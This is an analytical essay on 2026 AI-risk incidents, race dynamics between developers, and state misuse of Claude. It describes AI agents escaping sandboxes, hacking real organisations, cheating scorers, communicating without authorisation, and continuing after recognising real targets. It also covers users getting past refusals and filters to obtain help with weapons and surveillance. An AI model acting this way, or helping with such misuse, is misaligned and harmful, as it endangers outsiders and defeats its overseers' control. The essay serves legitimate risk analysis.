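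### Incidents at other developers

OpenAI's admission prompted Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models broke into real systems belonging to three organisations. The earliest case dated from April. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing company had left the connection open. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed the break-ins.

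The three models involved behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with a fictional target. In all four runs it came to recognise that the company was real, although in two of them it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise. It never stopped because the company was real. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. It reasoned that this would be wrong on the real internet, but then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. An unreleased research model broke into one company's application and stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

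Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. This view is persuasive for the research model and fairly persuasive for Mythos 5. It is harder to accept for Opus 4.7, which continued after identifying its target as real.

The evidence on other companies is thinner. In *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026*, an article on a small news site, Cross (2026) counts five cases across disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and reports that Meta's agents also left a test environment and reached an outside organisation. Cross separately mentions tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which agents took unauthorised action on the live internet.

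On the Russian site AndreyEx, *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* relays BleepingComputer's reporting on a case involving Google's Gemini. In October the research company Trajectory Labs told agents to obtain official answers to mathematics problems that did not exist, and never to give up. About 40 of them probed the live website of Epoch AI, which runs the mathematics test in question, for administrators' credentials and private records. When the researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the site, some agents returned to the real one. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could not confirm this. The case deserves less weight than the others because an outside group ran the experiment and its instructions almost invited this behaviour.

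California made further allegations when it sued OpenAI in November. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the state alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but publicly reported only 27 such incidents. The complaint lists episodes involving the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government websites. No court has tested these claims, and an "incident" is not necessarily a successful attack.

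Mills (2026) had already reported in *Scoop* in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. A count of 27 and a count of tens of thousands measure different things. Until developers agree on what to count, nobody can calculate an accident rate from such numbers or tell whether it is rising.

OpenAI denies that it systematically neglected safety. According to Inc. Russia, it also replied that all large AI developers face such risks and that the lawsuit singles out one of them. That may be a reasonable complaint about the lawsuit, but in making it OpenAI also concedes part of what critics of the rogue-actor framing argue.

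### Misalignment, negligence or a laboratory leak

OpenAI explains the attack partly as misalignment and lists four patterns: cheating to get a higher score, persistence at impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and readiness to adopt other agents' goals. The best evidence for this reading is probably what METR calls "self-risking experiments", in which agents volunteered to wreck their own chance of completing a task so that the others could learn something about the scorer. Excessive zeal for an assigned task cannot easily explain this behaviour. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls the incident a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

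An essay in the Breakthrough Journal, by two writers who describe themselves as sceptics of technological doom, finds little sign that the agents acted of their own volition. It argues that they learned to cheat in training because OpenAI failed to detect the cheating and so rewarded it. The company then gave them impossible tasks, an almost unlimited computing budget and a poorly secured test environment, and switched off its usual safeguards. The essay therefore attributes the attack to ordinary negligence in training and security. It adds that the fuss over misalignment has diverted attention from the more obvious danger of people misusing AI, which is the reverse of the claim that rogue-state and terrorist framings divert attention from the main risks.

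The essay also calls misalignment incoherent because people apply the term both to a model that follows an instruction to make a bioweapon and to one that breaks its instructions. The objection has some merit against loose usage, but in the technical sense the bioweapon case is misuse, which removes most of the inconsistency. The explanation from training is also compatible with misalignment, since it describes how the agents might have acquired the unwanted aims.

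A stronger point in the essay is that every prominent incident involved models in settings designed to test their limits, and that there is no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercial products with reasonable safeguards. The first claim is slightly too strong, because OpenAI's agents built their first message board during training, prompted by a task to find a missing file. The second is consistent with OpenAI's finding that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold under the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT. Even that reduction may leave some attempts when a company runs tens of thousands of agents at once.

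California's attorney general makes the negligence case more bluntly, calling the incident "entirely foreseeable" (quoted in Lecher (2026), *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*). The decision on 27 June to let the run continue seems the most damaging fact for OpenAI here, because its staff knew by then that agents were breaking out of their assigned roles.

Kenneth Rogoff, the Harvard economist who wrote the Business Standard column, compares the episode with a laboratory leak. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, similarly compares it with the Morris worm, a program that spread across the early internet in 1988 and that he describes as an experiment that escaped the lab. Much of the comparison holds, since researchers deliberately made something dangerous to study it and failed to contain it. But unlike a virus, these agents searched for a way out for days and told one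 another what they had found. Containment that is adequate for a passive hazard may therefore fail with a capable agent.

These explanations are compatible, since misaligned behaviour explains why the agents tried to get out and poor security explains why they succeeded. The distinction matters mainly for the remedy, because if negligence were the only cause, better security should end the problem. California alleges that on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its controls, another agent escaped during training and contacted an outside chatbot. The state says OpenAI detected this within minutes but the run continued for two more hours. If that is right, misaligned behaviour and poor security both persisted after the first round of fixes.

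### From an intrusion to a catastrophe

All of these explanations place the cause inside a frontier developer. The cases therefore establish one part of the location claim, that developers' own systems can do real harm to outsiders without any malicious person directing them. But the claim is about catastrophes, and a string of small intrusions is weak evidence for it. The agents were trying to get a test score. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July, and OpenAI shut the models down after it discovered what they were doing. California calls such episodes losses of control, but people could still stop these systems, although for eleven days in July OpenAI did not know that it needed to.

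Some safeguards were off during the tests, which is a fair point in OpenAI's defence. The company had disabled the filters that normally block hacking so that it could measure what the models could do, and its monitoring of the agents' reasoning did not cover these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach, but the company improved that system with knowledge of the incident, and an alert on 27 June had already failed to stop a run. Developers also have good reason to test each new model without its safeguards, so they will keep running their least understood systems under these conditions.

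People who see rogue states and terrorists as the main sources of AI risk can also cite this incident. A group of agents broke into a well-known technology company in a few days without anyone directing them, and a criminal or hostile government could want agents that do the same. OpenAI warns that open-source models will soon have comparable abilities and that others may deliberately use them this way. Anyone who raises their estimate of the risk from accidents because of this case should probably raise their estimate of the risk from misuse too, and the case is little help in deciding which to raise more.

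The attack provides somewhat more evidence about attention to AI risks. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the state's new law on frontier AI did not require OpenAI to disclose the attack. That is a striking gap in a law aimed at companies like OpenAI, but the gap doesn't show that fear of terrorists caused it.

Schneier thinks the attack would have caused an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company. For several days neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI knew where the attack had come from, and Hugging Face reasonably suspected a malicious attacker. A government that made the same assumption about an attack on its own networks might retaliate against a rival for an accident the rival had not yet noticed.

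## The 2026 dispute over slowing down and the effect of racing on safety

Two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for the AI industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that a commercial "race to the bottom" makes the dangers of AI worse. Donald Trump rejected a slowdown because he thought the United States had to keep its lead over China. Their disagreement matters for the location claim because, if racing makes careful developers careless, some of the risk is structural and would remain even if no terrorist or hostile state ever got hold of a frontier model.

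### How a race can erode safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, describe the mechanism with a simple model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, whatever precautions the other teams took.

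A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 no team cares who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. When µ is high, skill matters much more than cutting corners.

Suppose all the teams can see one another's capabilities, and the best team leads the next by Δ. To overtake the leader, the second team must set its safety lower than the leader's by Δ, which gives it a chance of success of s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e). Cutting corners therefore pays only if s − Δ is greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e. The leader can raise its safety to Δ/e without tempting the second team to overtake it, but no higher. (If Δ/e is more than 1, the leader can be completely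 safe.)

At maximum enmity, a leader who is ahead by 0.2 runs an 80% risk of disaster, while a lead of 0.8 cuts the risk to 20%. Averaged over all possible leads, the risk for n teams is 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) when µ is at most e. When µ is greater than e, the formula has an additional term, (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)µⁿ), because some leads are then large enough to allow complete safety. With two teams, e = 1 and µ = 1, the risk is two-thirds.

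The result changes if no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that gives up a little safety is slightly more likely to win, which gains it se/µ per unit of safety given up, but it also makes a disaster more likely if it wins, which loses it 1/n per unit. The gain and loss are equal at s = µ/(en), so the risk of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), or zero once µ reaches en. The two teams in the example would choose s = 1/2 and run a 50% risk.

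Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know only their own capability, x. Such a team chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), capped at 1. The overall risk is 1 − nµ/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) when µ is below en − e + 1, and (en − e + 1)ⁿ/((n + 1)µⁿ) when µ is above it. The table below applies these formulas to four cases.

| Case | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows all capabilities |
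|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Risk falls when teams are less hostile to each other and when skill matters more. Adding teams usually raises it. Less obviously, risk is lowest in every row when teams don't know where they stand, because a team that knows it is only just ahead has a reason to take more chances.

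The model assumes that one team wins everything, that more safety always means less speed, and that no government can step in, so these percentages are not forecasts. The model shows how people who all want to avoid a disaster might still make one likely, but it cannot measure how strong the pressure to put speed ahead of safety is in the real industry.

The model also gives some support to the case for keeping the United States ahead. Since the leader's safety is Δ/e, a bigger lead allows more caution, so widening the American lead, for example by restricting chip exports, could make AI safer. But the benefit disappears if the policy makes the rival more hostile in the same proportion. If the lead doubles from 0.2 to 0.4 and enmity doubles from 0.5 to 1, the leader's safety stays at 0.4.

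*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) complicates the argument for a bigger lead. In its model, two states can each deploy a risky technology at once or wait until they understand it better, and the laggard may catch up. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is far behind, the laggard waits, so a close race is more dangerous. If they are very hostile and the laggard is fairly capable, it deploys at once because that is its only chance of winning, and the risk to both states falls if it catches up. A modest lead over a hostile and capable rival may therefore be worse than either a large lead or none.

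Stafford and colleagues also find that safety research can increase the total risk. When a powerful version of a technology becomes somewhat safer, states that had avoided it may start to use it. Past a certain level of safety, further improvements do reduce the total risk. Better engineering alone may therefore not cancel the effects of a race.

### Pledges and pauses at the companies

A 2026 change to Anthropic's safety policy fits the simpler model, because it made the company's caution depend on something like Δ. Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February, Semafor reported that the company had dropped this pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

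This is fairly good evidence that competition affects safety, because it comes from a company whose founders set out to be more careful than their rivals. But Anthropic's weaker promise doesn't show that the company then trained or released a model it would otherwise have held back.

There was also evidence on the other side that summer. In July employees signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", a phrase Amodei later used. After its security failures, OpenAI slowed its scaling for a time and paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), according to The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate*. OpenAI says the run stayed on hold until 28 August. That month Anthropic announced that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. The Associated Press reported another pause in training at OpenAI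 in late September. Meta delayed its Muse agent over safety concerns, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, pointed out that the company had not asked its rivals to do the same.

These pauses count against any claim that a company in a race can never slow down alone. But the two at OpenAI and Anthropic whose length is known lasted weeks, and they followed failures in the companies' own systems, when another break-in might have been worse for the companies than the delay. They are weak evidence about whether a company would pause for six months to study a danger that had not yet caused any trouble.

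### Amodei's plan and the replies

Amodei gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI systems are increasingly helping to build their successors, which he says has made progress drastically faster since about the summer of 2026. The second is the Hugging Face attack, which he regards as a warning for every developer. He fears, without claiming to have calculated it, that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

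Amodei rejected earlier calls for a pause because researchers in 2023 would have had little to do with the time. The models of that period could not act coherently enough to deceive or attack anyone, so studying them would have revealed little about how dangerous systems behave. Current models do misbehave in ways that researchers can study, and Amodei thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

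Amodei's plan has three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees, so that the evaluators could check safety practices and report incidents. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, Amodei sets out four levels of possible agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause.

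Anthropic committed itself only to the evaluators, who could discover that a company was moving too fast but would not themselves slow it down. The steps that would limit the pace depend on competitors or governments. One would expect this from a company that believes its own account of the race, since slowing down alone might just give its position to someone else. It also means that Anthropic has given up little so far by supporting a slowdown.

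Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with Amodei and also promised to admit evaluators. Trump did not agree. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) cites his remark that "whoever wins AI wins", and Mint's *‘Trump, Xi Too Consumed To Save The World From AI’* reports that he called the safety warnings a "sick conspiracy".

The plan also drew criticism from both the American and Chinese sides. *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) sided with Trump. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, saw the plan as an attempt to preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony" in advanced technology, according to *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (Alberto). These critics disagree about which country would gain, but both judge the plan by its effect on the race between the two countries. That is some evidence of a structural problem, because a proposal to make everyone safer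 is hard to accept if either side thinks it will lose ground.

Anthropic seems to have acted on its promise. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* reports that the company hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. If that figure is right, Accenture has a strong financial reason to keep its client happy. The article also questions the independence of METR, which Amodei suggests as an evaluator, because Open Philanthropy provides some of its funding. Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister.

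By December Amodei had published a second essay, which lists five elements that he thinks any effective AI law should contain. He presents them as a minimum and opposes broad preemption, which would let federal law override state AI rules. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei assumes good management and moderate caution can make the risks very small. He also thinks Anthropic's strategy works against itself, because the company's attempt to set an example by developing powerful AI responsibly encourages competitors not only to copy its safety practices but also to race towards superintelligence.

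### The case against racing

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that racing is bad even for the likely winner. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that at least equals the most competent people in every kind of mental work. They define a state as racing if it makes its decisions about advanced AI mainly to reach AGI first. Advocates of racing expect the winner to gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough superiority to dominate the world.

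The advocates' view resembles a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum express this as payoffs for each state, which they then revise in two steps. They use the numbers only to rank the outcomes.

| Outcome for one state | Advocates' view | After counting the risks | After doubting the prize |
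|---|---|---|---|
| Neither state races | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Only its rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |

They lower the value of a joint race because racing makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely. These include a takeover by misaligned AI, a gradual handover of power to machines, a preventive war by a state that fears losing, a social collapse set off by rapid disruption, and domination by whoever controls an obedient AGI. Better alignment would directly prevent only the takeover. Preventing the others also requires laws, treaties and institutions, which take time to build.

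Racing also weakens alignment research. A test that reveals a dangerous model is of little use if competition keeps the developer from stopping. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation before a more capable one replaces it. Advocates of racing reply that safety researchers need advanced systems to study and can also use them as assistants. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this may be true but argue that it supports having such systems at some point, not as soon as possible.

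Racing alone has less benefit because being first may not bring dominance. Dominance might require a system many levels ahead of the rival's, and the rival could steal the model's weights or sabotage the project before the gap grew that wide. If AI began to improve itself very quickly, the leader might pull far ahead but lose control of its own system, and then nobody would win.

Even the payoffs in the final column do not by themselves make restraint the better choice. If the rival holds back, a state gets 3 whether or not it races, but if the rival races, the state gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. The case for restraint would be stronger if a joint race were worse than losing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider this possible, because human extinction may be much worse than a rival's dominance, but they leave it out of the payoffs.

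Their argument therefore depends on whether one state can influence the other's decision. They think it can, because a state that races persuades its rival that racing is necessary. They think enforceable agreements, inspections and sanctions could make restraint safer, but that the threats of sabotage Hendrycks and colleagues recommend could only delay a race. They take no position on whether a state should race against an opponent that is certain to race regardless, because they think no opponent is certain to do so.

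In 2025 they also denied that a race to AGI was under way. They noted that governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between rival countries, and many leading models were open-weight. A year later, Amodei's account of faster progress makes their denial harder to believe about the American companies. His account is weaker evidence about China, and an American president's talk of a race is not evidence that China has joined one.

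### The case for staying ahead

People who want America to keep its lead can accept most of this and still object that a less careful rival might win. If somebody is going to build the technology anyway, a careful developer that drops out may make the outcome worse. Amodei makes this argument when he says that not building AI may leave it to authoritarian powers. Anthropic has argued separately that democracies must lead because leading countries can shape the rules and norms for AI, and that their present lead depends on computing power.

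The argument depends on the rival being less careful, and there is little evidence for that. The most serious incidents described so far happened at American companies, although this may partly reflect what companies in each country disclose. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. A slightly better model does not obviously bring military dominance over a country with strong factories, energy supplies and engineers. Bauschard also asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh those strengths.

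The argument also assumes that slowing down would give up the lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* disputes this. It estimates that Chinese developers are about 6 to 7 months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods, for example through *distillation* (training a model on another model's outputs). If following closely saves Chinese developers about six months, and American companies hold each new model back for an extra six months, Chinese developers lose roughly six months of models to learn from, so the gap might hardly change.

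ChinaTalk expects limits on computing power to reduce the American lead more, though probably not to eliminate it. Each step up in capability takes a multiple of the computing power needed for the last, so a company that gives up a large share of its chips falls behind by less than one might expect. These are one analyst's estimates, but they weaken the claim that any American restraint would put China in front.

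Delaying releases best protects the lead but does the least to prevent accidents inside the companies. It does not slow the growth of capabilities, as ChinaTalk acknowledges, and an unreleased model carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face. Limits on computing power or automated research would address that danger more directly but would reduce the lead more.

The New Indian Express column sees a similar tension in Amodei's proposal, which calls for the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. It applies a newer model, from researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, in which the leader may pause while the laggard sprints to catch up. In that model, the danger ends when the laggard becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, but a shortage of chips does not end it. The column concludes that Amodei should have said much more about sharing incident data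 with Beijing.

An agreement with China would also have to be verifiable. Amodei compares a speed limit on self-improving AI to the Cold War treaties on missiles. But satellites could count missiles, as the column points out, whereas a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks much like one where it is answering users' questions. Until inspectors can tell the difference, each government has some reason to fear that it would be slowing down alone.

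### China as an argument against regulation

Some critics think AI companies talk about China mainly to avoid regulation. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how Alexandr Wang, later a co-author of *Superintelligence Strategy*, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement the day after Trump's inauguration in 2025 to tell the new president that "America Must Win the AI War". Transformer also cites an essay against safety regulation in which the investor Marc Andreessen called Chinese dominance the greatest single risk of AI.

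Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that OpenAI, for example, has opposed some rules, including rules on training models with copyrighted material, arguing that they would harm America's chances against China. OpenAI has a commercial reason to make this argument, because free use of copyrighted work saves it money whatever happens in China. The argument could still be correct and sincere, since losing access to training data could also slow a company down.

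Amodei faces nearly the opposite accusation. The American Conservative argues that his rules would create a cartel, because large companies can afford to comply and new ones cannot. The Indian Express reports similar complaints from technology executives and investors. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) accepts that competition for customers and investors makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the company currently winning set the pace for everyone.

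Self-interest can therefore explain both a company's opposition to regulation and its support for it, so it is a poor guide to whether the company is right. A company's position on a rule that would hurt it is more informative. Amodei wants regulation that covers every American frontier developer, including Anthropic, even though it would not cover China. That is hard to reconcile with simply using China as an excuse, but Anthropic could also afford to comply more easily than a smaller American competitor could.

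## How hostile states used Claude, 2025–2026

On 10 September 2026, two days before its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, Anthropic published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, a 154-page report on the misuse of its models. It covers operations that Anthropic shut down between December 2025 and August 2026, from espionage and missile design to fake dating apps. Many of the cases involve people linked to Russia or Iran, neither of which can train a leading model of its own.

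The table sorts 37 of Anthropic's case studies by actor. An operation counts as having reached a result if it took private data, published material or contacted a target. That definition excludes prototypes, plans and dossiers compiled from public sources, some of which may turn out to matter more. The table omits seven Chinese AI developers that Anthropic accuses of copying its models.

| Actor | Cases | Reached a result |
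|---|---|---|
| Actors linked to Russia or Iran | 10 | 5 |
| China-based states, contractors and researchers | 8 | 2 |
| Criminals and one political hacker | 5 | 5 |
| Weapons cell in northern Yemen | 1 | 0 |
| Other governments, companies and political groups | 8 | 7 |
| Biology researchers in unnamed countries | 5 | 0 |

Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable or new, so the counts don't show how common each kind of misuse is. None of the case studies concerns North Korea. Its operatives may have used other models or gone undetected, or Anthropic may have left those cases out.

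### Russia and Iran

The most serious confirmed state operation was Russian. Anthropic connects it to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that Western governments tie to Russian intelligence. The hackers targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, including ministries, embassies and makers of military drones. They took email from at least eight organisations and stole the complete software kit for a drone's vision system. They also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency.

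Claude mainly helped the group work faster. Security companies normally slow down attackers by learning to recognise their tools, which the attackers then have to rewrite. In this operation, AI agents checked whether security products had detected the group's malware and, if so, rebuilt it until the products no longer detected it. Anthropic concludes that a capable attacker can now, at least in theory, change its tools faster than defenders can learn to recognise them.

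The Iranian case that drew the most attention was less advanced. An actor linked to Iran used Claude to compile handbooks on American naval forces in the region and to recommend targets. The material came from public sources, including ship and aircraft transponders, websites that revealed naval movements, and photograph captions that named US personnel. The actor also listed known security flaws in shipboard equipment. Anthropic does not report that anyone used the handbooks in an attack.

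Everything in the handbooks was already public, so Claude mostly saved the labour of finding and sorting it, which can still be a real gain. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) argues that the effort of analysis protects many people and facilities more than secrecy does. In one test, a model read invented social media posts to work out which accounts belonged to the same person. It took about 11 minutes to assess a typical sample of 37,000 words, which a human analyst would need about two and a half hours just to read.

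Much of the other Iranian activity targeted Iranians. Two units linked to paramilitary and domestic security agencies used Claude to build surveillance tools, including a browser extension that was disguised as a prayer-times tool but built to harvest people's identities from social networks. One of the units analysed 155,216 tweets and picked out 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. State propaganda offices used Claude to plan campaigns in several languages. Arguments for nonproliferation usually concern weapons that could kill many people, so they tend not to cover this sort of repression, even though embargoed states used Claude for it.

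Russia's weapons cases are harder to attribute to the state. A freelance team used Claude to write software for a swarm of attack drones that could select human targets and detonate without a person's approval. The team trained its recognition system on footage from Ukraine and loaded some code onto circuit boards, but Anthropic found no sign of a working weapon. Anthropic does not think the team was a Russian state body. In another case, a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to look for ways around European export controls.

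### The missile cell in Yemen

The closest case to terrorism involved a group in northern Yemen that was working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with a planned range of more than 2,000 km, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic version. Its members used several copies of Claude as an engineering team, with one writing guidance software, another doing research and a third checking the code. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of their requests. The group test-fired a guided rocket and within hours asked Claude why the test had apparently failed.

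JNS's *Anthropic reveals Yemenis vibecoding ballistic missile guidance* calls the group's members terrorists and suggests that they probably belonged to the Houthis, the Iran-backed movement that controls northern Yemen. Anthropic neither names the group nor calls its members terrorists. The Houthis govern territory, fight a conventional war and already have missiles. If they were behind the work, it was more like a small state's weapons programme than Aum Shinrikyo's, so the record contains no clear example of a terrorist cell gaining a capability from Claude.

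Outside opinion suggests the gain was modest. In the Associated Press' *Users in Houthi-held Yemen tried to develop advanced weapons with AI*, a Houthi official called it "unreasonable and illogical" that the movement would depend on open sources for its weapons, although he had an obvious reason to deny it. Trevor Ball, a weapons analyst at Armament Research Services, told the agency that the Houthis were nowhere near able to build hypersonic missiles. He thought they probably wanted to rely less on Iranian shipments.

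The Houthis later struck Riyadh's airport with missiles whose range and accuracy reportedly surprised Saudi Arabia. UA.News' *Anthropic says Houthis used Claude to develop missiles*, which relays a Polish broadcaster's report, puts the toll at 14 dead and more than 300 injured. It notes that nobody has established whether Claude played a part.

### Surveillance and military work in China

Four of the eight Chinese cases concern surveillance. In the most intrusive, an actor who spoke no Arabic used Claude to approach people in Syria who might inform on Uyghur armed units there. Claude helped sort material from more than 100 WhatsApp groups, identify people who were short of money or separated from their families, and write messages in Syrian Arabic. It also translated the replies during the conversations. Anthropic does not say whether anyone agreed to inform. It believes, with low confidence,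 that the actor was a contractor for Chinese state security.

Another operation gathered material on Catholic cardinals, Tibetan Buddhists, Taiwanese Presbyterians and followers of Falun Gong, looking for scandals or other leverage. Local police and security offices used Claude to track petitioners at home and dissidents abroad. In one case Claude refused to write a report, but after more prompting it produced guidance that named ten private citizens for "control", which includes coercive questioning and close monitoring. Anthropic doesn't report what happened to those people.

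Three more cases involved military research. One researcher built software for choosing which radars and air defences to jam or attack first, and midway through changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. Another case concerned a defence against torpedoes, and the third concerned American microwave weapons. These projects produced documents and software, and Anthropic reports no fielded weapon.

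The remaining case was a hacking campaign against about 50 organisations. Two of its operators were undergraduates in Hunan province. They used Claude to look for unknown flaws in security products, including while they were away from their computers, and took personal data from an education company and a Southeast Asian government agency. Their method resembled that of GTG-1002, a group Anthropic had exposed in November 2025 and linked to the Chinese state. GTG-1002 had used Claude to carry out much of an espionage campaign autonomously, and by September 2026 Anthropic was finding the same approach among every class of attacker it investigated.

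### Criminals and other governments

Criminals got results in all five of their cases, though this may only be because successful crimes are easier to notice. People Anthropic suspects of belonging to the ShinyHunters extortion group stole more than a terabyte of data from one technology company and got into airline systems that held tens of millions of passenger records. A lone French-speaking hacker, pursuing political targets rather than money, broke into at least 14 of 42 organisations. Measured by the volume of stolen data, criminals probably did more damage than Russia and Iran, but the Russian operation was more serious because it targeted a country's government and weapons suppliers during a war.

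Anthropic argues that states now differ from criminals more in intent than in sophistication, because AI supplies labour that once only a state could afford. None of the hacking operations relied on a technique new to defenders. That gives some support to Narayanan and Kapoor's preference for ordinary defences, although the Russian group's self-repairing malware suggests that those defences will have to work faster.

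Some of the largest operations served governments that the rogue-actor framing leaves out. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to build the state intelligence service a system that covers about 25 million SIM cards. It can collect calls and texts, recognise voices and produce a dossier on any phone number without a warrant. Another actor, whom Anthropic links with high confidence to officials of the United Arab Emirates, ran about 300 fake social media accounts and wrote testimony for delivery at the UN Human Rights Council. Neither country is embargoed, so a policy aimed only at Russia, Iran and North Korea would have missed both.

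### The five biology cases

Anthropic withholds the names of the countries and institutions in its biology cases, so readers can't attribute the cases to an embargoed state or to China. It says the people involved were working scientists and that it does not claim they meant harm.

The first case began when a safety filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to study changes that would make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread more easily and evade immunity. The application described the work as civilian, but the research was to take place at a military institute. The request came through a commercial platform that gave researchers in unsupported countries access to American models. The platform's developer responded to Claude's refusals by sending sensitive requests to a competitor's model. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned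 within days, and Claude later helped edit papers from the continuing research.

In the second case, a researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how a dangerous bird flu adapts to mammals. Such work could help scientists recognise a pandemic strain early or help someone make one. Anthropic's filters limited the researcher to two of the company's weakest models, and Anthropic judges that Claude gave mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design.

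The third case was a grant application on how poxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, evade the immune system. Opus 5, a much stronger model, drafted all of it in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and the experimental design. The filters did not block this because the stated aim was to weaken a virus. The last two cases involved software for redesigning venoms and toxins, work that can produce painkillers as well as poisons. The filters mostly did not block this work either, because Anthropic had designed them to keep novices away from known weapons.

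Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions. It found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and only some had notable potential for misuse.

These cases are good evidence that state-backed laboratories want to use American models for sensitive biology and will hide their identity to get access, but they offer little evidence that anyone is preparing an attack. Anthropic says that they do not show an imminent biological threat from Claude, and Ynetnews' *Iran used American AI to track US Navy ships* notes that the company did not call any of them a terrorist plot.

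### Dependence on an American service

All of the embargoed-state cases involved a service that an American company controls and can withdraw. Many of the actors made an effort to hide their locations, and some came back after a ban, which suggests that they thought the alternatives were worse. The danger from hostile states therefore also depends partly on a frontier developer, whose filters and account checks affect what those states can do.

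Anthropic reports that the misuse involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Its most capable families, Fable and Mythos, were involved only in one case of illicit copying. This is only somewhat reassuring, because a model's overall capability is a rough guide to the harm it can do. When Anthropic asked models to write guidance software for a simulated attack drone, Opus 5's software hit the target on 20% of launches and Mythos Preview's on 13%.

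In the same tests, Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight alternative to Claude, hit the target on only 1.6% of launches. But it was nearly as good as Sonnet 5 at locating photographs, with a typical error of about 385 km for each model, compared with 37 km for Mythos Preview. An embargoed state that lost access to Claude would therefore lose a good deal of help with drone engineering, but less with some kinds of intelligence work. All the drone tests were simulations, and even the best model failed almost completely when the target was camouflaged or took evasive action.

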